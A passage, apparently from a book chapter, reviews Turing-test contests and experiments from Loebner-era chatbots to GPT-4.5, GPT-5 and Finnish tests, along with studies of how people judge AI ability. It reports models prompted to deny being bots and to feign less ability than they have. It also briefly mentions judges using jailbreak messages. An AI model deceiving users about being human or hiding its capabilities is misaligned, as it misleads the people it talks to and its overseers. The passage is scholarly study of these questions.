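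Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, reports that the programs did considerably worse in 1995 than in earlier years. This is consistent with the theoretical arguments, but the judges had changed as well as the topic limits. The 1995 judges all worked in the computer industry, most of them as computer journalists, whereas the 1991 judges had no such background. Both changes would have hurt the programs, and the results of one contest are not enough to separate their effects.

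One person's recollection provides a little evidence that the choice of judges mattered on its own. A writer in American Heritage who had judged one of the contests with set topics recalled always being able to tell after a couple of questions whether the partner was a person or a computer. A suspicious judge may not need much freedom of topic to expose a weak program, so some of the drop in 1995 probably came from the new judges.

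Whalen's experience is more telling because he competed under both sets of rules. His question-answering program suited a contest with fixed topics, but an open one gave him serious problems. He responded by inventing a character who would have little to say about most things. The program played a university cleaner who knew no books or newspapers because he could barely read, and who missed prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner's boss suspected him of stealing a radio. Whalen hoped judges would ask about the radio, and he stored answers for those who did.

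The organisers had abolished the topic limit, so entrants used personas to try to keep judges on a narrow subject. Judges who followed the story got good answers. One asked where the cleaner worked and learned the name of the building. When the same judge objected to the cleaner's rudeness, the program could only print replies like "Huh?" Whalen refused to use irrelevant replies and lost to Weintraub, whose program produced them constantly. Whalen concluded that judges preferred to introduce their own subjects and would forgive an irrelevant reply more readily than an admission of ignorance.

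Hutchens entered the 1996 contest partly to show how futile it was. He read the transcripts of all the earlier contests and gave himself a month to write a program called HeX.

1. It searched each sentence for keywords and looked for a stored reply that it had not yet used.
2. If it found none, it checked for the tricks that judges commonly played, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a prepared joke.
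3. Failing that, it called a routine that strung words together according to how often they followed one another in a collection of text. It used the result only if it contained enough of the judge's keywords.
4. As a further resort, it put part of the judge's sentence into one of several hundred templates and sent it back.

Hutchens had noticed that word-for-word repetition exposed programs more than anything else and that long replies seemed more human than short ones, so he designed HeX to avoid repeating itself and to give long replies. HeX won the 1996 prize, although neither feature made it better at understanding a sentence.

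Another entrant had gone further and made his program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions, which left a smaller sample of conversation to assess.

The contest continued for more than twenty years. In 2000, judges at Dartmouth College talked to six programs and four people for about 15 minutes each (The Dartmouth, *College hosts computer IQ contest*, 2000). The contest now offered $25,000 for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person in text, but nobody ever won it. In 2007, Loebner still used screening questions such as what a hammer is for and whether a train is faster than a plane. The best-known later result came in 2008, when a program called Elbot deceived 3 of 12 judges in five-minute conversations.

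A chatbot called Mitsuku won five times between 2013 and 2019. By then it could keep the public entertained online for long stretches, but judges who were trying to spot the machine could still do so. In 2019 the organisers dropped the human confederates and let the public vote for the best chatbot, so the last contest was not a Turing test.

The record up to 2019 fits the view that restrictions helped the early programs. No program in the open contests seems to have matched the result of Weintraub's program, which five of ten judges took for human in 1991, although computers had become far more powerful. The comparison is rough because the judges, the length of the conversations and the entrants changed from year to year.

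### Eugene Goostman

A chatbot called Eugene lost the 2001 Loebner contest. In June 2014, under the name Eugene Goostman, it competed in a Turing test that Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah organised at the Royal Society in London. Judges held five-minute text conversations with two hidden witnesses at once, one human and one machine. Ten of the 30 judges (33%) took Eugene for the human. The University of Reading announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, and newspapers around the world repeated the claim, making the chatbot briefly famous.

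The program played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov, one of its developers, explained that a boy that age can claim to know anything without being expected to know everything. The boy's nationality also excused odd English and gaps in what a British judge might consider common knowledge. The program often changed the subject and asked the judge questions. Like the second-grader in the 1991 contest, the character got the benefit of the doubt that adults give children.

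Warwick and Shah defended the result on two main grounds. Their event, unlike many earlier ones, had no set topics or questions. Eugene's judges had also fallen short of the 70% chance of correct identification after five minutes that Turing had written about. The second argument treats Turing's forecast as a pass mark, and the objections to that still hold. The first argument is stronger, because judges could ask Eugene anything, which they could not do with Weintraub's program in 1991. But this freedom mattered less because Eugene's persona excused most wrong answers, and a judge who divided five minutes between two witnesses had time to ask each only a handful of questions.

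The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried the online version and published the conversation on his blog. He asked which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest, and the program said that it couldn't choose just then. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it suggested something between two and four, perhaps three. The online copy may have differed from the one at the Royal Society, but a thirteen-year-old from any country could answer the shoebox question. The referees in 1991 had regarded a similar question, whether Washington is bigger than a breadbasket, as a trick.

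Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of claims about AI, argued in *The New Yorker* that the result mostly showed how easy it is to fool people. He suggested replacing the test with one where a program watches any television programme or online video and answers questions about it. A persona would be little help on such a test, because a program that dodged every question about the plot would score zero.

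### Winograd schemas

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, the University of Toronto computer scientist Hector Levesque had already objected that the Turing test rewards deception and evasion. He proposed replacing it with a test that was easier to run, made up of short questions about pronouns. The test is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used an early example.

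In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," anyone can see that "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" becomes the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a program can't find the answer from word order, and the question-writers tried to avoid cases in which one noun appears with the adjective more often than the other does. Answering correctly seems to require some knowledge of objects and containers. A program can't succeed by charming a judge, because there isn't one, and guessing will get about half of the questions right.

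At first the Winograd Schema Challenge seemed to work. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of the questions right, well short of the 90% needed for the $25,000 prize. Language models then improved quickly. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, scored 90% on the original collection after training on a large set of similar problems that they had written. Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern later helped write a review titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

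RoBERTa was a real advance. It could resolve pronouns that had defeated every earlier program, and its method, training on huge amounts of text, soon gave other models much broader abilities. But RoBERTa's own abilities were narrow. Its makers had trained it to fill in missing words, and it could not hold a conversation. It therefore could not take the Turing test, even though it had nearly mastered the pronoun test proposed as a replacement.

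Levesque and his colleagues designed a test with objective scoring and no judge, persona or room for evasion. Using it to judge general capability still meant generalizing from one task. They had chosen that task because they could not see how a program might do it without common sense, but their reasoning depended on the methods available to programmers at the time. Dennett's quick-probe assumption has the same weakness.

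### What the judges' mistakes were worth

Dennett, who chaired the Loebner committee for several years, expected the contest to teach more about social psychology than about AI. Shieber doubted it would teach much about either, because nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment. The contest records do show many mistakes by judges, and those about the human participants are more revealing than those about the programs.

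Education Week's *Focus on Technology* printed transcripts from the third contest, held in December 1993, in which eight journalists judged five people and three programs. Five of the judges mistook a person discussing abortion for a program. This person gave short answers, claimed to be pro-life, then claimed to be pro-choice, and finally admitted to deceiving the judge for the sake of a good argument. Two judges made the same mistake about a martial-arts enthusiast whose English was uneven. The judges therefore got at least seven of their 40 verdicts on people wrong, or about 18%. They had two conversations with each terminal, 18 minutes in all, so a lack of time does not explain the errors.

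Confederates could also improve their results by technique. According to Hutchens, the confederate whom judges ranked most human in 1994 attributed the result to being irritable and openly rude. Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?* is a first-person account by a confederate at a later contest, who filled his replies with personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. No judge mistook him for a machine. Since these people were all human, their scores must have measured something other than whether they could think, and the programs' scores probably did too.

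Even experts can be fooled when they have no reason to be suspicious. Smithsonian reports that Epstein, who had spent two years working out how to tell programs from people, later corresponded for four months with a chatbot he had met online before he realised what it was. Much like the psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY, he had no reason to suspect a machine. How often a machine deceives people who are trying to catch it is therefore a poor guide to how often it would deceive people who aren't, and vice versa.

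The contests were much weaker evidence about the programs. No fixed program, such as an unaltered ELIZA, took part every year as a control, so an improvement in the winner's score could have come from gullible judges or dull confederates. With a panel of ten or twelve, one judge's whim could also move the result by eight or ten percentage points. And because Loebner insisted on awarding a prize every year, the best entry won one however poor it was.

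That encouraged entrants to work on evasion and put researchers off. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI research, called the prize "obnoxious and stupid" (Salon, 2003) and offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop. Loebner pointed out that the contest would end when someone won the grand prize, so Minsky would owe the winner $100 and was in effect a co-sponsor.

Because researchers did not take part, the winners were a poor guide to what computers could do with language. Around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed instructions to move simulated blocks around a table. It could also answer questions about where the blocks were and explain why it had moved a particular one. Hutchens considered it probably the most advanced of the early conversation programs, but thought it would have had no chance in a Turing test because it could talk only about blocks.

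## Controlled Turing tests with language models

Unlike the Loebner contests, the experiment in which GPT-4.5 had a 73% win rate used a control program and a large pool of judges. Jones and Bergen entered a version of ELIZA as the control, recruited 284 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Other researchers have run tests with different models, prompts, time limits and judges. In one test, the judges made a single mistake in 37 games, and in another they were right about half the time.

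### The five-minute games

Of the 284 participants, 126 were psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 came from Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for online studies. Everyone played eight games, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge sent the first message in each of two side-by-side chat windows and had up to five minutes before choosing the human and giving a reason.

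In their four games as judge, people met four kinds of machine witness. The first was GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, and the second was Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with the same prompt. The third was one of these two models without the persona prompt. The fourth was a control, either ELIZA or GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that also had no persona. The results cover 1,023 games.

| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, online workers | Overall |
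|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule is lenient because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, and every machine would have passed if the judges had answered at random. They included ELIZA to rule out random answering. Judges chose the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so they were paying some attention. The rule's leniency still shows in the results for the online workers, where GPT-4.5 and Llama also passed without a persona, on about 70 games each, although they lost more often than they won.

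GPT-4.5 with the persona passes even without a lenient rule, since judges in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more than 50% of the time. Llama with the persona achieved this only among the online workers.

GPT-4o and ELIZA had the lowest win rates, and the two were nearly equal even though GPT-4o could do vastly more. Without its persona, even GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Some judges who picked ELIZA explained that it was sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. By 2025 people expected AI to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966, didn't fit that expectation.

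Every machine did worse against the undergraduates than against the online workers, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on shared knowledge, such as current slang or where to get lunch on campus. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, but they were more accurate than the online workers with all but one type of question, so the choice of questions probably explains little of the difference. Because the human witnesses came from the same two groups as the judges, the win rates cannot show whether the students were better judges or were simply easier for one another to recognise as people.

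### What the judges asked

The rules let judges ask anything, as Turing and Dennett wanted. But the median conversation had eight messages, so a judge typically saw about four answers from each witness, and most judges used them for small talk.

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions into types, and a game could count under more than one. Judges made small talk about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19%, they asked directly whether the witness was human. In 13%, they tested whether the witness knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the chat window. Only 12% of games included a question testing knowledge or reasoning, the category that covers Turing's chess and addition problems.

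The 73% is therefore much weaker evidence of general capability than the rules of the game would suggest. The judges' habit of making small talk restricted the subject almost as much as the Loebner committee had, so a model that was hopeless at arithmetic would have done almost as well. For someone worried about fraud, however, small talk is a fairly good sample, because a swindler who poses as a stranger online also begins with it.

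Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions (for example, by telling it to ignore them). Both approaches were rare, and the 1991 Loebner rules had banned gibberish. Jones and Bergen caution that these questions may not be effective in themselves, because the judges who thought of them may have been more perceptive to begin with. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. A language model has read an enormous amount about experiences such as being in love, though people may expect a machine to struggle with them.

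The judges' stated reasons were mostly about the witnesses' manner. They cited linguistic style in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%, and many could only say that one witness felt right. They were most accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions, such as always returning them, or a gap in the witness's knowledge. One judge wrote of a witness, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." In 1950 Turing expected judges to recognize a machine by its failure at things people can do, but they can also recognize a language model because it knows too much.

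### What the persona hides

The slangy, introverted 19-year-old in the persona prompt resembles a character from Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party study. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the instructions for that earlier character. Jones and Bergen told the model to be young and "kind of sassy", and added, "You're not very knowledgeable about stuff and not afraid to admit that fact." The character was also bad at maths. When the models had a persona prompt, judges in two-party games took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time.

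Temtsin and colleagues compare this character to Eugene Goostman, the supposed 13-year-old, and suspect that it made the judges more lenient in the same way. The two personas are similar but served nearly opposite purposes. Eugene's age excused the program's limitations, whereas a language model playing someone who is bad at maths is hiding an ability it has. A win with such a persona is evidence that the model can convincingly appear less able than it is. That skill is worrying in some settings, but a judge who sees only the character learns almost nothing about what the model knows.

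### How a machine can beat real people at seeming human

A machine can seem more human than humans do, because judges can only compare each witness with their own expectations, and people differ in how well they meet them. If both witnesses were people, one might be picked as the human most of the time because of a livelier manner or a few well-placed typos. The average person would be picked in half of such games, and a machine could beat that average by doing what the more successful people do.

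The contest was also uneven. GPT-4.5 always played a character that had done well in earlier games, while its opponents were students and online workers who had signed up and played themselves without coaching. Jones and Bergen accept that people might have done as well as the model if someone had told them to act like a slangy 19-year-old. This is plausible, since the Loebner confederate who prepared his style beforehand was not taken for a machine by any judge.

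Jones and Bergen's results give some support to their claim that simple tricks alone could not win a three-party game. GPT-4.5 and Llama played the same character from the same prompt, but GPT-4.5's win rate was 17 percentage points higher, so the prompt alone does not explain its success. ELIZA, which relies on simple tricks, lost to real people about three times in four.

A head-to-head comparison corrects for a judge's leniency but not for false beliefs. If judges think that slang is a mark of humanity, the witness with more slang will tend to win, and adding a real person who writes in full sentences makes the problem worse. Fluency was probably necessary to win most games, since a witness that couldn't follow the conversation would lose however much slang it used. Among fluent witnesses, style could easily decide the result, as appears to have happened in a later test in Finland.

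### Longer games

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which judges could not stop before 15 minutes were up. It involved 205 online workers and 396 games. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the study used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed, although GPT-5 was only marginally above chance.

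It would be a mistake to read the fall from 73% to 59% as the effect of ten more minutes, because the model had changed too. Llama and ELIZA make for a fairer comparison, since they were the same and the judges came from the same website. Llama's win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be chance, but both are in the direction one would expect if extra time helps judges a little. (The later judges had probably also had more practice with chatbots.)

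Temtsin and colleagues, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, removed the time limit and let each conversation continue until the judge had decided. The judge and the human witness sat in separate rooms. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which the judge tries to tell a man from a woman, to use the judges' error rate as the standard for the machine. Judges correctly identified the woman in 16 of 37 games, about as often as they would have by guessing. When they had to tell a human from GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, they were right in 36 of 37.

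This is a clear failure by Turing's own standard, and the sample is large enough to rule out bad luck. Temtsin and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that short time limits may explain why machines have passed elsewhere. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and the median game against the machine lasted about 12 minutes. Jones and Bergen's judges had 15 minutes and could not tell GPT-5 or Llama from a person.

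The prompt is a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at the university, to answer "in formal language" in at most two sentences, to make frequent grammatical errors and to rarely ask questions back. Students don't usually chat in formal language full of mistakes. The prompt also told the model to pause before each answer to simulate typing, which a language model can't do just by writing text. Before the experiment, the researchers checked that the model would deny being a bot, give itself a gender and stay in character for ten questions, whereas Jones and Bergen chose their prompt because it fooled people.

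Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models. It might extend to other models with that prompt, but how GPT-5 and Llama performed in the 15-minute games makes it hard to extend any further.

### A test in Finnish

A model's English might be convincing because so much of its training text is English. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) therefore tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, which has far less text to learn from and a wide gap between its written and everyday forms. They predicted that Finnish judges would recognize it as a machine.

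Each of the 36 people who finished the test was a judge and a human witness at the same time. A judge's question went to one other participant and to the model, and both answers appeared together. The judge then said which respondent was human, how sure they were and why. After at least three of these rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

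The prediction failed, and the model passed by the standard that Segersven and Henttonen had set. With only 36 games, however, that standard is easy to meet, and the results are also compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time in a larger study. Although the games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, the judges asked only about five questions each on average, hardly more than in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and spent part of the time answering other people's questions.

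Sixteen of the judges gave colloquial Finnish as a reason for thinking a writer was human. In the 23 rounds where they did so, they were right twice, undecided six times and wrong 15 times. In one round, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other said not to worry so much about what people think. The judge picked the second as the human's because it had a missing comma and an informal verb form.

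A trick can win a head-to-head comparison when judges treat convincing everyday Finnish as a sign of a human writer. That rule would have worked a few years earlier, when it was hard to imagine a machine writing such Finnish. Language had also been the most reliable clue in earlier games of this kind, where people tried to pass as members of a group they did not belong to. Judges in the Finnish test did better when they attended to personal memories, tastes and experiences. They may also have done better when they looked for the known habits of language models, though the evidence for that is weaker.

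Segersven and Henttonen also changed who wrote the persona by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a student or working adult between 18 and 35 who forgets details, dodges some questions and doesn't know everything. In the prompt, the character's aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be credible as an ordinary person. The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of the human's answer, which removed length as a possible clue for judges.

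GPT-4.5 failed to work out a convincing manner during the game, but ChatGPT 5.2 could evidently describe one when asked beforehand. This weakens the complaint that researchers, not the model, deserve credit for a persona's success. The Finnish test does not show whether newer models can succeed without a persona, because nobody in it played against ChatGPT 5.2 without one.

Success in one community may not carry over to another. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

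### Passing as one particular person

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge has to tell someone they know from an impersonator. For the machine version, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, a personality profile and a short autobiography of one of the authors. They also let it search about 434,000 messages from a decade of his chats. The judges were friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years.

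Judges picked the machine as the real author in 7 of 10 rounds when it competed with another friend who was pretending to be the author, and in 7 of 20 when it competed with the author himself. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The second is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 57%, so the machine may have imitated him poorly or very well. The author was also answering two judges at once in those rounds, which may have made him less convincing.

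The rules resembled those of the first Loebner contest. Each round had a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and players who asked unrelated personal questions forfeited the prize. The researchers sensibly discouraged these questions because one about last year's birthday present would have ended the game at once. But the rule removed the questions on which a friend has the greatest advantage over a machine. The judges also did not know that a machine was playing, though 6 of 20 said when asked afterwards that they had suspected one.

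Judges who correctly identified the machine tended to notice that it exaggerated the author's style, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting. One judge noticed that it did not argue back when insulted, whereas the author would have. The machine had learned his style from his messages but did not adapt it enough to the situation.

### Shorter chats and judges who only read

The largest live test was an online game called *Human or Not?*, which more than 1.5 million people played in 2023. Each player chatted with one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players were right in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against bots. The number of players makes these figures very precise, but they only measure two-minute chats with the bots of 2023. Temtsin and colleagues note that some players pretended to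 be bots, so some of the wrong guesses were about people who were trying to mislead their partners.

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The researchers collected answers from people and from 37 AI systems on six narrow tasks. The three language tasks were captioning a picture, giving the first word that comes to mind, and conversation. The other three were naming the main colour in a picture, listing the objects in it, and predicting where a person's eyes would move. In each test, a judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

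In a 2025 preprint of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, judges did only slightly better than chance at telling humans from machines. In conversations, they recognised humans 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, an average of about 57%. They were right a little less often about word associations, and longer conversations helped them only modestly. When the chatbot Blenderbot talked to another machine, judges labelled it human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did people who were talking to each other.

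These judges could not ask questions, which may have mattered a lot. In an earlier version of the same work, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues also held a live three-party test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, another OpenAI model. Judges who questioned it themselves, for between 1 and 20 exchanges, identified it every time, whereas those who read conversations had found it harder to spot than most of the other systems.

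Colby and Hilf had predicted much the same for PARRY, but the comparison between live judges and readers is confounded. The live judges chose the questions and also had clues that readers lacked. The human participants typed on phones, with natural variation in speed and length, and GPT-3.5 sometimes said that it was an AI.

The study's AI judges were simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort answers into human and machine. Using only the captions and not the pictures, they recognised 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones, compared with 67% and 46% for human judges. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, since they had training and the people had none, and in conversations they did poorly on systems that were not in their training data. Still, the captions differed in ways that people did not notice, so human judges' failure to tell two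 witnesses apart does not show that the witnesses are alike.

The best imitators were not always the best at the task. A captioning model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP on standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing for human. This suggests that passing for human is an uncertain guide to quality even within one narrow task, which makes it a doubtful guide to performance on tasks the judges never saw.

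### Which differences explain the conflicting results

Results of the live three-party tests against general language models ranged from 0% to 73%. The table omits Jones and Bergen's other conditions and the Personal Imitation Game, in which judges answered a different question.

| Model and prompt | Time | Judges picked the machine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, slangy 19-year-old | 5 minutes | 73% of 254 games |
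| GPT-5, same persona | 15 minutes | 59% of 150 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, persona written by the model | No limit | 44% of 36 (8% undecided) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, student using formal language | No limit | 3% of 37 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, randomly generated profile | 1 to 20 exchanges | 0% |

A small experiment that Temtsin and colleagues describe belongs near the bottom. In it, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games.

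Interrogation time explains little of the difference between the older and newer models' results. The judges who caught GPT-4-Turbo mostly took less than 15 minutes, and those who caught GPT-3.5 sometimes saw only one answer. A much longer interrogation might still expose the newer models, since judges in the 15-minute games saw only about eleven answers from each witness. Jones and Bergen suggest games of an hour or more.

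The two-party format probably makes a machine's task easier, because the judge has no real person to compare it with and may misjudge how many witnesses are machines. This could help explain why GPT-4 reached 54% in a two-party test while GPT-4-Turbo managed 3% in a three-party one. But the prompts, exact models and settings also differed, and any of these might account for much of the gap. Every test in the table had three parties, so the format can't explain why those results disagree.

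The models towards the top are newer, which probably made some difference. But newness alone doesn't explain their results, because GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona, while Llama 3.1, an older model, won most of its games with it. The newer models also had better prompts. The two oldest models were given a formal manner or a random profile, while the newer ones were given personas written specifically to seem ordinary.

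Differences between groups of judges can be large too. Llama's win rate was about 20 percentage points lower with students than with online workers, whether or not it had the persona. That difference could turn a narrow pass into a failure, but it is too small to explain the gap between 73% and 3%. Knowledge of AI may help judges. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other judges did. In Jones and Bergen's games, people who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate, but familiarity with chatbots is different from professional experience with them.

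Only the effect of the persona is well established, because Jones and Bergen varied it while keeping the model, time limit and pool of judges the same. The model, prompt and setting all differed between their experiment and the one in New Zealand. Researchers could separate these effects by testing GPT-4-Turbo and a current model with both prompts and having the same judges question all four combinations. Using judges who had practised with feedback, or offering judges money for correct answers, might also lower the highest scores.

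## Experiments on how judges and users form beliefs about AI ability

Paying judges for accuracy and giving them feedback may help less than one would hope. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed people short self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites, some written by real users and the rest by language models. In the three main experiments, readers identified the source correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. Readers who could earn money for accuracy scored 51.6%, and readers who learned after each answer whether they had been right scored 51.2%.

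The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random, and they shared some wrong ideas about how machines write.

| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It was a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | A machine | A machine |
| Grammatical mistakes | A machine | A person |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | A machine | A person |
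| First-person wording and family topics | A person | Neither |

Jakesch and colleagues then asked 1,300 other people whether the texts were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who had written them. A rule that attributed a text to a machine if at least a third of its raters called it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. People could therefore notice useful signs, but when they had to judge who wrote a text, they also relied on signs that were useless or misleading.

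A machine can exploit such habits. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict readers' verdicts and used them to select machine-written profiles that were likely to seem human. New readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a program can mention family more often without being more intelligent.

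These experiments used language models from before ChatGPT, so the list of cues is now mostly of historical interest. Readers sometimes do better than chance, as they did in *A moral Turing test* when identifying moral judgments written by a language model, even after researchers had tried to make the judgments sound human. They still relied on first-person wording. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* suggests that most people have never properly tested their ability to spot machine-written text, so those who overrate it have no reason to change their minds.

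### Readers and live judges

Many people know chatbots mainly through other people's conversations with them. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 109 students transcripts from an earlier two-party Turing test. The students correctly judged whether a witness was human or AI 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the judges who had held the conversations. They judged the most successful GPT-4 witness to be human in 78% of cases, and real people in only 58%, but they recognised ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time.

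Much of the gap between the two groups probably came from differences in who was in them, rather than from the live judges' ability to ask their own questions. The live judges had come from social media, while the readers were psychology students. In 2025, Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the comparison in *Judging the Judges*, with live judges and readers from the same student population. Live judges were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, a difference that could easily be chance.

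The most likely explanation for the small difference is that the live judges made little use of their freedom to ask anything, much like the judges in Jones and Bergen's games, who mostly kept to small talk. Better questioning might still help, since these judges may not have been good at it.

The evidence for the persona's effect is stronger. Readers in the 2025 experiment judged GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time when it was prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes, more often than they judged real people to be human. They judged it to be human only 30% of the time when it was simply prompted to convince the judge.

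### What users hear beforehand

Users have usually heard what a chatbot is like before they talk to it. The MIT News article *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such a description. They asked 310 people to talk to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour. They told some that it cared about their wellbeing, some that it had no motives, and some that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and half to a version of ELIZA.

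Among people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it. In the neutral group, 79% believed that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative believed that. The description also affected how competent people thought the chatbot was. Those who expected a caring chatbot rated its mental-health advice more highly, although the researchers assigned the same two programs to every group.

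The difference these users perceived was at least partly real. People who believed that the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, and GPT-3 replied more warmly, so their conversations diverged from those of other users. Scientific American reports that this did not happen with ELIZA. With a modern language model, a user's expectations help to produce the conversation, so two users with opposite expectations could each find good evidence for their own. A user may therefore describe a conversation accurately and still be wrong about the model.

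### Raters who reward style

People can mistake manner for ability even when they compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied a cheap way to improve a weak language model. They trained weak models to imitate a large number of ChatGPT's answers, many of them from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 raters then compared the imitators' answers to 255 new requests with ChatGPT's. The raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

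The researchers were impressed too, until they ran more specific tests of factual knowledge, problem-solving and programming. Although the training had taught the imitators to write like ChatGPT, it had not given them ChatGPT's knowledge. They did no better on these tests than before the training, and sometimes did worse.

One of their examples shows how raters could miss this. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, most of it correct. The imitator's answer had the same layout and confident tone, but every part of it was wrong. A rater would have needed to know the subject, or spend time looking it up, to tell which answer was better. GPT-4 rated the imitators much as people did, so replacing the human raters with a language model would not have solved the problem.

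The raters were partly right. The original models often failed to follow instructions, and the imitators stayed on task, which is a real improvement. "Equal or better" also counts ties, so the 70% doesn't mean that most raters preferred the imitator. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model to imitate ChatGPT on only one type of factual question, using 6,000 of ChatGPT's answers, it became much better at that type of question and came close to ChatGPT.

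These were small models from early 2023, so the conclusion about imitation as a method may be out of date. The problem with raters affects any evaluation in which people choose the answer they like but can't easily check it, including public leaderboards that rank chatbots by such votes.

### The human generalisation function

People can't try a language model on every task, so they have to guess where it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function. It takes a question that someone has seen a model get right or wrong and returns that person's updated belief about whether the model will get a different question right.

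They measured it as follows.

1. A person reads a question and says how likely a language model is to answer it correctly.
2. The person sees how a model answered another question.
3. The person returns to the first question and gives a new estimate.

The difference between the two estimates is the amount of generalisation. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

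For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, probably wouldn't change anyone's opinion of its arithmetic. The researchers had to train a program to find pairs that would change people's minds. This counts against the idea that people infer general capability from any success. But nobody in this experiment had a conversation with a model, which would have contained many answers.

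When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Those who saw Llama-2, a model from Meta, work out where one footballer was playing after a series of swaps became more confident that it could do the same for another, but it got an almost identical question wrong. Their inference would have been sensible about a colleague, because a person needs the same skill to answer both questions.

Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. A program trained on the responses predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. This may not be a bias, because a mistake is more surprising to someone who expects the model to be right and should change their opinion more.

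### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to explain why these beliefs matter. Model A can only do arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first.

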